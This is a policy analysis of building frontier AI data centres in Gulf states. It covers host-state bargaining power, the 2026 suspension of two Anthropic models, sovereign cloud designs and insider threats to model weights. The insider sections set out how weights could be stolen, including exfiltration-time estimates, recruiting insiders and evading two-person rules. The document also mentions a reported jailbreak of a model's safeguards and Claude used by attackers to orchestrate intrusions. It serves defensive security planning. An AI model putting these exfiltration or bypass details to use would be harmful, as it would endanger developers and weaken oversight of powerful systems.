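A simple example shows how the two sides' leverage might change. Suppose a site costs $10 billion. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre, according to Bank of America research cited in the Carnegie paper, so the equipment costs $8 billion. The example assumes that it all arrives at once and loses the same amount of value each year. The table uses a four-year life, which the Carnegie paper assumes, and a six-year life, the longest it mentions. The typical uses in the table are based on an outline by SiliconANGLE, a technology news site.

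| Time since delivery | Equipment value, four-year life | Equipment value, six-year life | Typical use from then on | Host's need for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $8 billion | Training large models | Low |
| Two years | $4 billion | $5.3 billion | Answering users' requests | Growing |
| Four years | None | $2.7 billion | Background jobs that can wait | High |
| Six years | None | None | Retirement | Complete |

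The host's position is strongest just after delivery, when the equipment is worth the most and the host needs nothing more from the supplier. Four years later, the equipment it holds is worth at most $2.7 billion, and it needs another $8 billion of equipment to keep the site competitive. Its position therefore weakens between deliveries and recovers with each new one, whereas in Vernon's model the host gains strength over the years.

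A supplier could reduce its exposure by delivering in stages. If $2 billion of equipment arrived every year and lost its value evenly over four years, an established site would hold equipment worth $5 billion just after a delivery and $3 billion just before the next. The host could never seize the full $8 billion, and it would always want another delivery within a year. By this reasoning, the slow arrival of chips in the Gulf has helped Washington in one way, whatever it has cost the companies.

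How fast chips lose value is in dispute. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accuses big technology companies of assuming unrealistically long lives for their equipment. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, and that demand for older chips is strong. Princeton CITP was also pessimistic, arguing that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s in a data centre short of power would make no economic sense at any rental price.

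Market prices have since supported the more optimistic estimates of how long chips stay useful. One-year rental prices for H100s, which first went on sale in 2022, rose 40% from their low in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. The same firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* found that H100s could still offer the best value for some training work. A Gulf host with cheap electricity might keep old chips running even longer, since Princeton CITP's argument depends partly on power being scarce. But the chip shortage also makes it harder for the host to find replacements elsewhere.

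The strength of the reply therefore depends on what the host wants. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwells now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the H100's generation did a year earlier. A host cut off from new chips could run useful services for years on its old ones, but would quickly fall behind the leading AI developers. The threat of a cutoff should work well on the UAE as long as the country hopes to be among those leaders, but would have much less effect on a government that only wanted computing for its own ministries and army.

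### What could break the reply

The supplier would lose much of its leverage if the host could buy good chips elsewhere. China can't yet supply them in large numbers. Just Security noted that the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which Malaysia announced in May 2025, involved only 3,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production was 1% to 4% of America's in 2025 and would be 1% to 2% in 2026. But chips that arrive in the Gulf at the end of 2026 will need replacing between 2029 and 2032, so China's capacity to export in those years matters more than its capacity now. The host already has alternatives to the supplier's AI models, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs for anyone to download.

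The threat to withhold future chips also does little to deter a host that needs the current ones only briefly. Three months is about 6% of a chip's four-year life, so a government that took over a new cluster for a single large training run or a short war could finish long before it needed replacements. Copying a model's weights would take even less time. Carrying out the threat might still punish the host, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

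The owner must also be able to withstand a break with the host state. When the Gulf deals were announced, an unnamed US official said that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE. If American developers came to depend on that facility for their best models, refusing to resupply it would hurt them too, so the threat to do so would be much less credible than a threat to abandon a small site.

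Washington has also weakened its own control through the July 2026 licence exemption for the UAE. In Just Security's view, the exemption gave away "control over compute" without any visible new security commitment in return, though Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. A later administration could restore the licence requirement, but only by changing the rule, probably in the middle of a dispute. Washington has more immediate leverage over Saudi Arabia, which still needs licences. An article in War on the Rocks calls American leverage in the Gulf "fragile" unless Washington can enforce its conditions.

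### Should frontier computing stay at home?

The strictest conclusion is that the United States should keep all frontier computing within its borders. The case is strongest for training the most advanced models, where a single failure could be irreversible. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND told Transformer that building abroad would make it significantly harder for companies to secure model weights. Just Security has suggested a partial version, under which the biggest cloud companies could place only a limited share of their AI chips abroad. It was mainly concerned that if building in the Gulf were easy, there would be less pressure to fix permits and power supply at home.

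Neither the Brookings paper nor the Carnegie paper goes as far as recommending a ban on foreign hosting. The Carnegie paper argues that the United States cannot build all the world's AI infrastructure itself, because of obstacles at home and other countries' data laws. The Brookings paper says that the risks do not necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable.

Brookings instead asks which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. It plans to compare types of computing, host countries' laws, security capabilities and strategic alignment, and who owns and runs each site. It will also ask which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy can fix. The project began in August 2026 and will take nine months, so Brookings has not yet said which countries or workloads would pass. The project's funding comes from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which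 builds data centres abroad.

The approach would separate jobs that might otherwise share a building. Suppose one hall in Abu Dhabi runs an older model for a local bank, while another trains a developer's next flagship model. If the UAE interfered with the bank's service, the provider could probably move it to another country. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, describes this kind of work as "migratory and price sensitive". If the UAE interfered with the training run, the developer could lose months of work and the weights of its best model.

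But a rule of "train at home, serve customers abroad" would be too simple. Brookings also counts running models for AI research as sensitive work. A provider that serves its newest model from Abu Dhabi has to put the weights there, so the rule must cover both which model is on the site and what it is used for. The host could also press for changes later. Chips approved for the bank's service can usually train models too, and under the obsolescing bargain the original restrictions may not last.

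### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would put more of the computing in friendlier countries. They propose a loose network of democracies, including Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and European states, that would build AI infrastructure together. Members would approve one another's investments faster, agree on rules for transparency and incident reporting, and do joint safety research. Export rules could also give members better access to chips. They cite the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which based access partly on a country's security relationship with Washington, but would prefer terms that allies help negotiate.

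They would still work with the Gulf states, but would avoid relying on them too heavily because of their ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance and the region's instability. Spreading sites across many countries would also give each host less bargaining power. The main obstacle is speed. Their own cost model ranks the UAE above every democracy they studied, mainly because the UAE builds faster.

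Democracies can also reopen bargains, as Canada did with its National Energy Program of the 1980s. According to research that Eden and colleagues describe, foreign oil companies defeated the program by enlisting the US government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments. A chip owner in Canada might face similar demands, but it would have more ways to resist them and less reason to fear that its chips would end up serving the Chinese military. The allies also have doubts about joining, because many are no longer sure they can rely on the United States.

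## The host state's case against foreign operator control

If an American company can switch off a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the UAE depends on that company and on the US government, no matter how much Emirati money went into the building. The arrangements that reassure US officials, such as foreign administrators and remote shutdown, make the site less dependable for the host. Stronger operator control therefore gives the host less reason to accept it.

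Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a country cannot stockpile AI capabilities, so an army or ministry that relies on a foreign provider could lose access in a crisis. American companies run 48% by value of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues reviewed, so many countries are exposed to this risk.

A foreign operator may also learn sensitive information about its host. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI policies, points out that the questions people ask an AI system can be as sensitive as stored records. A national oil company that plans its trading on a foreign-run service reveals its production forecasts and hedging strategy, and a ministry that asks for scenarios reveals which contingencies it is preparing for. If the operator is American, the CLOUD Act covers logs of these questions too. But no Gulf government has publicly called this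 a risk to its sovereignty, so it may not yet matter much in negotiations.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had released its Mythos 5 model only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, because the model was unusually good at cyber tasks. A few days before the cutoff, the company launched Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards for general use.

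According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Mythos and Fable, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that businesses using Mythos or Fable through the major cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the developer.

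The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown a serious "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Allied governments had no warning. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted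 partners" access to the most advanced AI.

Developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi also lost both models, as tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reported. The UAE had recently increased its stake in Anthropic, but this did not protect Emirati users. Less than two weeks before the order, Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX had backed the company's $65 billion fundraising round.

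The Commerce Department began relaxing the controls on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Four days later it dropped the requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide from 1 July with tighter safeguards (Bove, 2026). The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

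The law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that many European politicians misread the order when they called it a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans. When that failed, export control was the strongest tool immediately available. Export law applies to foreign persons, but American users lost the models as well.

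Christakis is probably right about the motive, but his account should not reassure a host state, because good relations with Washington are not enough to protect a government that can lose a service without being the target.

The immediate damage was probably modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that most users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to open models, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their public services. Abu Dhabi plans to automate all its government processes and become the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, so a similar interruption could do more harm there.

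### Why models are easier to withdraw than chips

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. The department had regularly sent such letters about semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

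A letter restricting chip exports stops future shipments, but chips already delivered keep running. When a customer uses a model over a network, the developer can cut off access within hours and restore it later. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with the work of COCOM, the body that coordinated Western export restrictions during the Cold War. COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the order restricted a running service.

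Hosting the models locally would not have solved the problem, since the cloud platforms lost them too. Local hosting might even strengthen Washington's legal position, because model weights leave the United States when a developer puts them on a server in Abu Dhabi. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, but doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export.

But this kind of control is also narrow. The order removed two models and left the Gulf's chips running. A host that lost an American model could turn to models with published weights. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies compared one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, with the leading American models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3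 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models in six or seven.

The host would therefore lose some of its ability to keep up with the best attackers. But it could still do most ordinary work, including much of cyber defence, such as sorting through security logs. The chip owner can quickly deny a host the best AI by withdrawing a model. Withdrawal would not stop a hostile government from using the chips for something else, and it would not affect weights that someone had already copied.

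### What hosts ask for instead

Governments that want more control demand that foreign suppliers store data in the country, have local staff administer the systems, allow encryption with keys they cannot use, and guarantee a set amount of computing capacity. Some go further and want a domestic company to run the whole cloud, using foreign technology under licence. "Sovereign cloud" is the usual name for a service that meets some of these demands, whichever they are.

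Microsoft, a foreign supplier, has a large role in Core42's sovereign cloud. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a system that could handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day between the government, residents and businesses. Microsoft's Azure cloud provides the computing and the software platform, and stores the data in the UAE. Core42 adds a program called Insight, which checks whether customers have set up their systems to comply with Emirati rules and warns them of problems. Customers manage their own encryption keys, which Core42 says it keeps in hardware outside Azure. G42's subsidiary Khazna was to house Azure's expansion in the country, according to Data Center Dynamics.

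France has a cloud that gives the domestic partner much more control. The French defence and technology group Thales set up S3NS with Google Cloud in 2022. StorageNewsletter reports that Thales fully controls the company and that only S3NS employees run the service, in data centres in France. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has approved the service under SecNumCloud, a standard for clouds that hold sensitive data. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that the standard covers who the administrators are and where they work, requires protection against foreign laws that apply abroad, and involves a yearly audit.

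Google still writes the software, but S3NS, a French company, analyses each update in a separate "quarantine" environment before allowing it into the live service. This could catch a hidden backdoor or a change that would disable the cloud, though a careful attacker might get past the check.

| Layer | Core42's sovereign cloud | S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Running the platform | Microsoft, with Core42 monitoring compliance | S3NS staff in France |
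| Writing the software | Microsoft, apart from Core42's Insight | Google |
| Approving updates | Microsoft | S3NS |
| Home jurisdiction of the platform's operator | United States | France |
| Likely effect of a US order to stop supply | Service could end at once | Service could continue but would age |

If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving Abu Dhabi, the emirate would keep its encryption keys but would have to move its systems to another cloud. If the US government barred Google from supplying S3NS, the French company could presumably keep running the last version it had approved. That version would become less secure without new fixes, and customers would eventually have to leave. S3NS's arrangement therefore makes a sudden cutoff much less dangerous, but the company still depends on Google in the long run.

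### Can splitting the layers satisfy both sides?

If the host and the foreign company control different layers, some of the host's demands can be met, but others require the same power that the chip owner needs. Suppliers of sovereign clouds say this division can give both sides what they want. In Fast Company Middle East's *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE*, Sherif Tawfik, who manages Microsoft's partnership with G42, says that Microsoft's security and Core42's local rules together offer "innovation without compromise".

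Data residency requirements conflict least with foreign operator control, because storing Emirati records in the UAE does not change who enters the computing halls, which customers can rent the chips, or who can shut them down. They also give customers a reason to use a local site. But they give the host limited protection, because an American operator still has to obey US orders.

Encryption keys are mostly compatible with the owner's control too. A hospital can hold the keys to its patient records while a developer holds the keys to its model weights, so neither can read the other's files. Keys for stored files don't by themselves hide the questions the hospital sends to a model, because the machines have to process them. Confidential computing can protect those questions during processing, though it makes misuse harder to detect.

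A contract guaranteeing capacity would stop the operator from giving the host's share to a higher bidder, but would not bind the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy when Anthropic withdrew its models, because the company was obeying the law. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access.

A promise between governments would be stronger than a commercial contract, but the history of satellite navigation suggests it might not satisfy hosts. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

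Local administrator rights are much harder to reconcile with the owner's control. Someone with full rights could open an account for a barred customer, alter the logs or copy a model's weights. The owner would then depend on the host's staff to prevent abuses that it had promised Washington it would prevent. Google can accept French administrators at S3NS because it supplies the technology and does not need to control the site. A chip owner does need that control if its export licence requires it to account for every machine and customer.

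One compromise would be to require both a local and a foreign administrator to approve every important change. This would make secret copying harder, but if the rule also covered shutting down the site, the host could block a shutdown by withholding approval.

Immunity from shutdown is incompatible with the owner's control. In a crisis, the owner may want to stop the machines before a hostile government can use them, while the host wants to be sure that no foreigner can stop them. A notice period would leave each side with part of the risk. If the operator had to give 90 days' notice, a hospital would have time to move to another supplier, but a hostile government would also have 90 days to use the chips.

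A more promising approach is for a government to run its essential services on a small cluster of its own and let a foreign company control the large commercial campus. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled infrastructure for sensitive government work would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of Stargate UAE's $30 billion.

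The European Union is considering a similar division for its cloud purchases. Under rules the European Commission proposed in June 2026, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, according to Nolan. The UAE already has some of what it needs to run such a cluster. One of its universities worked with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras on K2 Think, a reasoning model based on the Chinese company Alibaba's open Qwen models.

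A small cluster would still need imported chips, and the government would have to accept models somewhat behind the best. The government would also need its own copies of the weights, because the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July 2026.

The arrangement also reduces the chip owner's leverage. A host whose hospitals and ministries no longer rely on the American-run campus would lose less if service were cut off. But overusing the threat of a cutoff may also reduce that leverage. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to find or develop alternatives, even inferior ones.

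## What insiders can reach

Walls, locked halls and separate networks keep out people without permission to enter, but insiders already have it. Whether an isolated site in Abu Dhabi is as secure as its supporters believe therefore depends largely on whom the operator lets in, who employs them, and who could pressure them.

### The people inside a data centre

Most workers at a large site can reach something that matters, though few ever need to touch an AI model. The table covers the case where an American company runs halls leased from a local landlord. The employers would be different under other arrangements.

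| Group | What it can reach | Likely employer, which normally also does the vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Walls, ducts and cable routes, before the locks and cameras work | The landlord's contractors and their subcontractors |
| Guards | Doors, visitor records, camera feeds, deliveries | The landlord at the outer fence; the operator or a local security firm at the halls |
| Power and cooling staff | Plant rooms and the controls that keep the machines running | The landlord and the utility |
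| Hardware technicians | The inside of servers, spare parts, equipment awaiting repair or disposal | The operator, the equipment maker or a contractor |
| Network staff | Switches, cables and links to the outside | The operator inside the halls; a local telecoms company beyond them |
| System administrators | Accounts, software, logs and sometimes encryption keys | The operator, possibly with some staff working from abroad |
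| The customer's employees | Their own company's computing jobs, data and models | The customer |

The American operator directly employs only some of these people. On G42's Abu Dhabi campuses, its subsidiary Khazna presumably chooses the construction firms and plant engineers. G42 screens staff under the RTE, but its public description of the system leaves out who employs each group and who does the screening.

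Private vetting has limits even in the United States. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for sites that would have to withstand the most capable states. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Every candidate fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the employer repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. Candidates for the two most sensitive levels are also interviewed. The draft still calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether companies will need the government's help.

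Vetting local applicants is harder for an American employer in the Gulf. It would normally need the host government's cooperation to learn about an applicant's police record or links to the security services. If a host agency helps with the checks, it also learns who holds the sensitive jobs.

### Why a host can recruit insiders more easily

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the most widely used study of how a model might be stolen. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack. Those that work through people include bribery, extortion and getting the attacker's own candidate hired.

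Foreign intelligence services can try all of these in Texas, but their officers have to enter the country, approach the right employee and avoid the FBI. The host's own service avoids most of that work. Its government issues the residence permits that foreign technicians need, and can influence whom a local contractor hires. The service can find a local employee's relatives without crossing a border, and may also be able to compel cooperation by law. If the operator discovers a theft, the host government's police investigate it, even though that government may have arranged it.

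In its estimates, RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. The UAE has such a history. CSIS cites a *Wired* investigation of years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm. Their targets included journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and much of it reportedly became part of G42.

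This history is stronger evidence that the UAE could steal American models than that it plans to. The UAE would risk losing its supply of chips if Washington caught it, and it has reason to help keep Chinese spies out. Chinese officers would be on foreign soil in Abu Dhabi, as they would be in the United States. The host's advantage matters most if the host wants the models for itself or knowingly lets someone else take them.

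### Three things to protect

An insider could take chips, copy model weights or interfere with what the machines run. These call for different accomplices and leave different traces.

A thief would have to carry a stolen chip past the guards, and the theft would leave a gap in the inventory. A single server is portable, so a technician could plausibly remove one as a faulty part. Rack-scale systems are harder to steal. A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 system joins 72 chips, weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. A thief could take out one tray, but would then need suitable power, cooling and connections elsewhere. The chips approved for G42, Humain and Microsoft in 2025 were GB300s, so large thefts from a working data hall would take several accomplices and a lorry. Equipment is probably more exposed in storage, in transit or on its way to disposal, when nobody expects it to be running.

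Copying model weights leaves no such gap. The weights' main natural protection is their size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. An operator can also limit how much data leaves the site. The table shows how long it would take to send 2 terabytes out over connections of different speeds.

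| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The strictest limit would give the owner months to notice a leak, but it would also stop a commercial site from working. A site that produces a million tokens a second for its customers, at about four bytes each, needs the 32 megabits per second in the middle row for the text alone. A thief who could use a twentieth of that capacity unnoticed would need about 116 days to complete the theft. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very effective and burden legitimate users little, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still fail.

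Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying data out on a storage device. RAND therefore recommends banning devices near the machines at sites that have to resist capable states.

Weights can also leak from outside data centres. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but would increasingly keep them only in data centres. As that happens, data centre workers become more attractive targets.

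Integrity means that the machines run what the owner thinks they are running. An administrator could break it without removing anything, by replacing the model that serves a bank with an altered one, or by editing the logs so that a barred customer's work appears to belong to an approved customer. Brookings lists covert access for surveillance or manipulation as a danger alongside theft. RAND's study doesn't cover integrity, since it deals only with stolen, copied or imitated weights.

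Anthropic has built a partial check on integrity. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic describes a prototype that checks whether the output of its working systems comes from a specific set of weights. The company also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic to detect alterations, and found one rare and harmless fault. An owner in California could use a similar check to verify that the right model was running in Abu Dhabi.

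### Safeguards against people with access

The simplest safeguard is never to let anyone work alone. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two people with the highest level of vetting to be present in any area with access to the protected models. They would escort everyone else, including repair staff. Sensitive commands would also need two people's approval, which the software could enforce by giving each person only part of a key.

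A two-person rule assumes that the two people are independent. In Abu Dhabi, two local technicians might have the same employer and depend on the same government for their permits. The operator could require one member of each pair to come from abroad, but that would be expensive. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A two-person rule doubles that to 8.4, so ten posts would need 42 foreign staff and 42 others. The host could also stop renewing the foreigners' visas.

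Tamper evidence, such as seals and sensors that show whether someone has opened a machine, helps to reveal interference afterwards, but only if someone outside the insider's control checks it. For model weights, finding a broken seal is too late, because a copy may already have left the country.

Encryption can protect weights in storage, and RAND expects it even at its lowest security level. A thief who took a storage drive would find only unreadable data. But an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with enough access to the running machine might then be able to read them.

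Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that the machine's own administrator cannot read. It typically works together with remote attestation, a cryptographic check that lets a distant party confirm which hardware and software are running:

1. The owner sends the weights to the site in encrypted form.
2. The chip starts up, records which software it has loaded, and signs the record with a key built into the hardware.
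3. The owner's key server, which can be in another country, checks the signature and compares the record with an approved list.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the decryption key to the chip.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected area, runs the model and encrypts whatever leaves that area.

With confidential computing, a local administrator could restart the machine but not read the model. Many of RAND's experts independently named it as the next important step in protecting weights, although it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024.

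Research has shown that confidential computing is weaker against someone who has physical possession of the machine, which matters at foreign sites. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial systems exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. They also point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, instead of controlling this themselves. The GB300s that Washington approved for the Gulf are Blackwell systems, so they share this limitation. Better protection has to be designed into a chip, which takes years, and owners cannot add it to chips they have already installed.

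Attestation can confirm that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not who is behind a customer's account. On its own, it also does not prove which country the chip is in, so location checks are a separate tool.

If the owner holds the keys outside the host country and relations with the host break down, the owner can refuse to release the key the next time a machine restarts, leaving the stored weights unreadable. But machines that are already running have the key, so the owner would also need a way to stop them. A damaged cable could also prevent a restarted machine from loading its model by cutting it off from the key server.

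### RAND's security levels

RAND's study defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. The levels are cumulative, and each has a list of recommended measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guarded data centres, logs of sensitive actions |
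| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Few people with access to weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

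Insiders first appear as a threat at SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that has reached only SL2. The insiders considered at SL3 are people such as disgruntled employees, while an employee whom a capable state has recruited, trained and equipped is a threat at SL4 or SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

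The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) gives the newest overall estimate of AI companies' security, placing the leading developers broadly at SL3. It notes that Anthropic had adopted some measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and restricting outgoing data, though it restricted the data through the network, whereas SL4 requires doing so through hardware. If the estimate is right, the leading developers are not yet ready to defend their own systems at home against a determined state. A foreign site would have to be more secure than those systems to offer that protection.

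Even SL3 may overstate protection against insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models at the time, so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. This left out many of the people who could do the most damage, since the company defined sophisticated insiders as people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

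The company has since rewritten its policy and moved its security plans into the roadmap. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about release decisions. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centres to the roadmap, saying this mattered more as it built more of its own. It aims to achieve most of the planned security improvements by July 2027.

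### Does a cloud provider's technician count?

People other than an AI developer's own employees can also reach its models. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic runs its Claude models in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Habryka thought that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights, and that Anthropic probably had no reliable way to see who had entered the data halls.

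Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied the same protections everywhere it deployed its models, including clouds. Another Anthropic employee said that the policy did not cover the scenario because people with access at the hosting companies counted as insiders. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read the word that way. He estimated that this reading expanded the group of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. The employee doubted this, saying that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders with authorised access to the weights.

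Part of the disagreement is about what "access" means. Few people at a hosting company have permission to open the weights, but many more can physically reach the machines. The number who can reach the machines matters more for a site in Abu Dhabi, because a host that recruits a technician does not need the developer's permission.

Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would attempt such a theft within a year. Each would risk a huge scandal and the loss of its customers. A company close to a government may weigh the risk differently. G42 also has a commercial reputation to protect, but its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

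### Documented cases

In the clearest recent case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. The room had no security camera when the device was installed. OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the recorder and trace it to an engineer, then called the FBI.

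Agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The Department of Justice charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He had joined the company in 2025 (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, so the case is not evidence that the Saudi government was involved.

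Insiders can leak valuable knowledge without taking any model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) concludes that some of the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Isolating a data centre does little to protect this knowledge if the engineers who work there also know how the models were made. A developer can reduce the risk by sending abroad only staff who run the machines.

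The case also shows the advantage of operating at home. OpenAI could turn to police who wanted to catch the culprit, and the arrest came nine days after the discovery. An American operator in Abu Dhabi would have to take its evidence to the Emirati authorities, who might act as quickly against a Chinese agent but probably not against one of their own agents.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a different kind of breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. This happened on the day Anthropic began releasing the model to a limited set of users. The intruders could use the model, but the reported breach did not involve its weights. Even perfect screening of Anthropic's own employees would not prevent this kind of breach, and a large campus in the Gulf will depend on many more contractors.

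Weights have leaked too. RAND knew of at least one definite leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a leak that the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

There appears to be no public case of someone stealing a leading model's weights from inside a data centre. That is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public.

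### What AI-run intrusion changes

AI systems now carry out much of the work of breaking into networks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude over the previous six months. The company says AI's role has grown from assistant to "orchestrator". Attackers are also faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

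In the British and American tests of July 2026, the strongest models usually completed the simulated attack on a corporate network. This ability weakens sites that rely on separate networks, because few are completely separate. An isolated facility in the Gulf may have no connection to the host's systems, but it still has to respond to customers' requests and receive software updates. A similar model could use a single forgotten maintenance link to start moving through the site's network.

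Isolation can also delay security fixes. Careful operators test each update before they let it into a closed network, which may take days or weeks. That delay added little risk when attackers needed months to exploit a flaw, but if they need only hours, anyone who gets inside may find many known flaws still unpatched.

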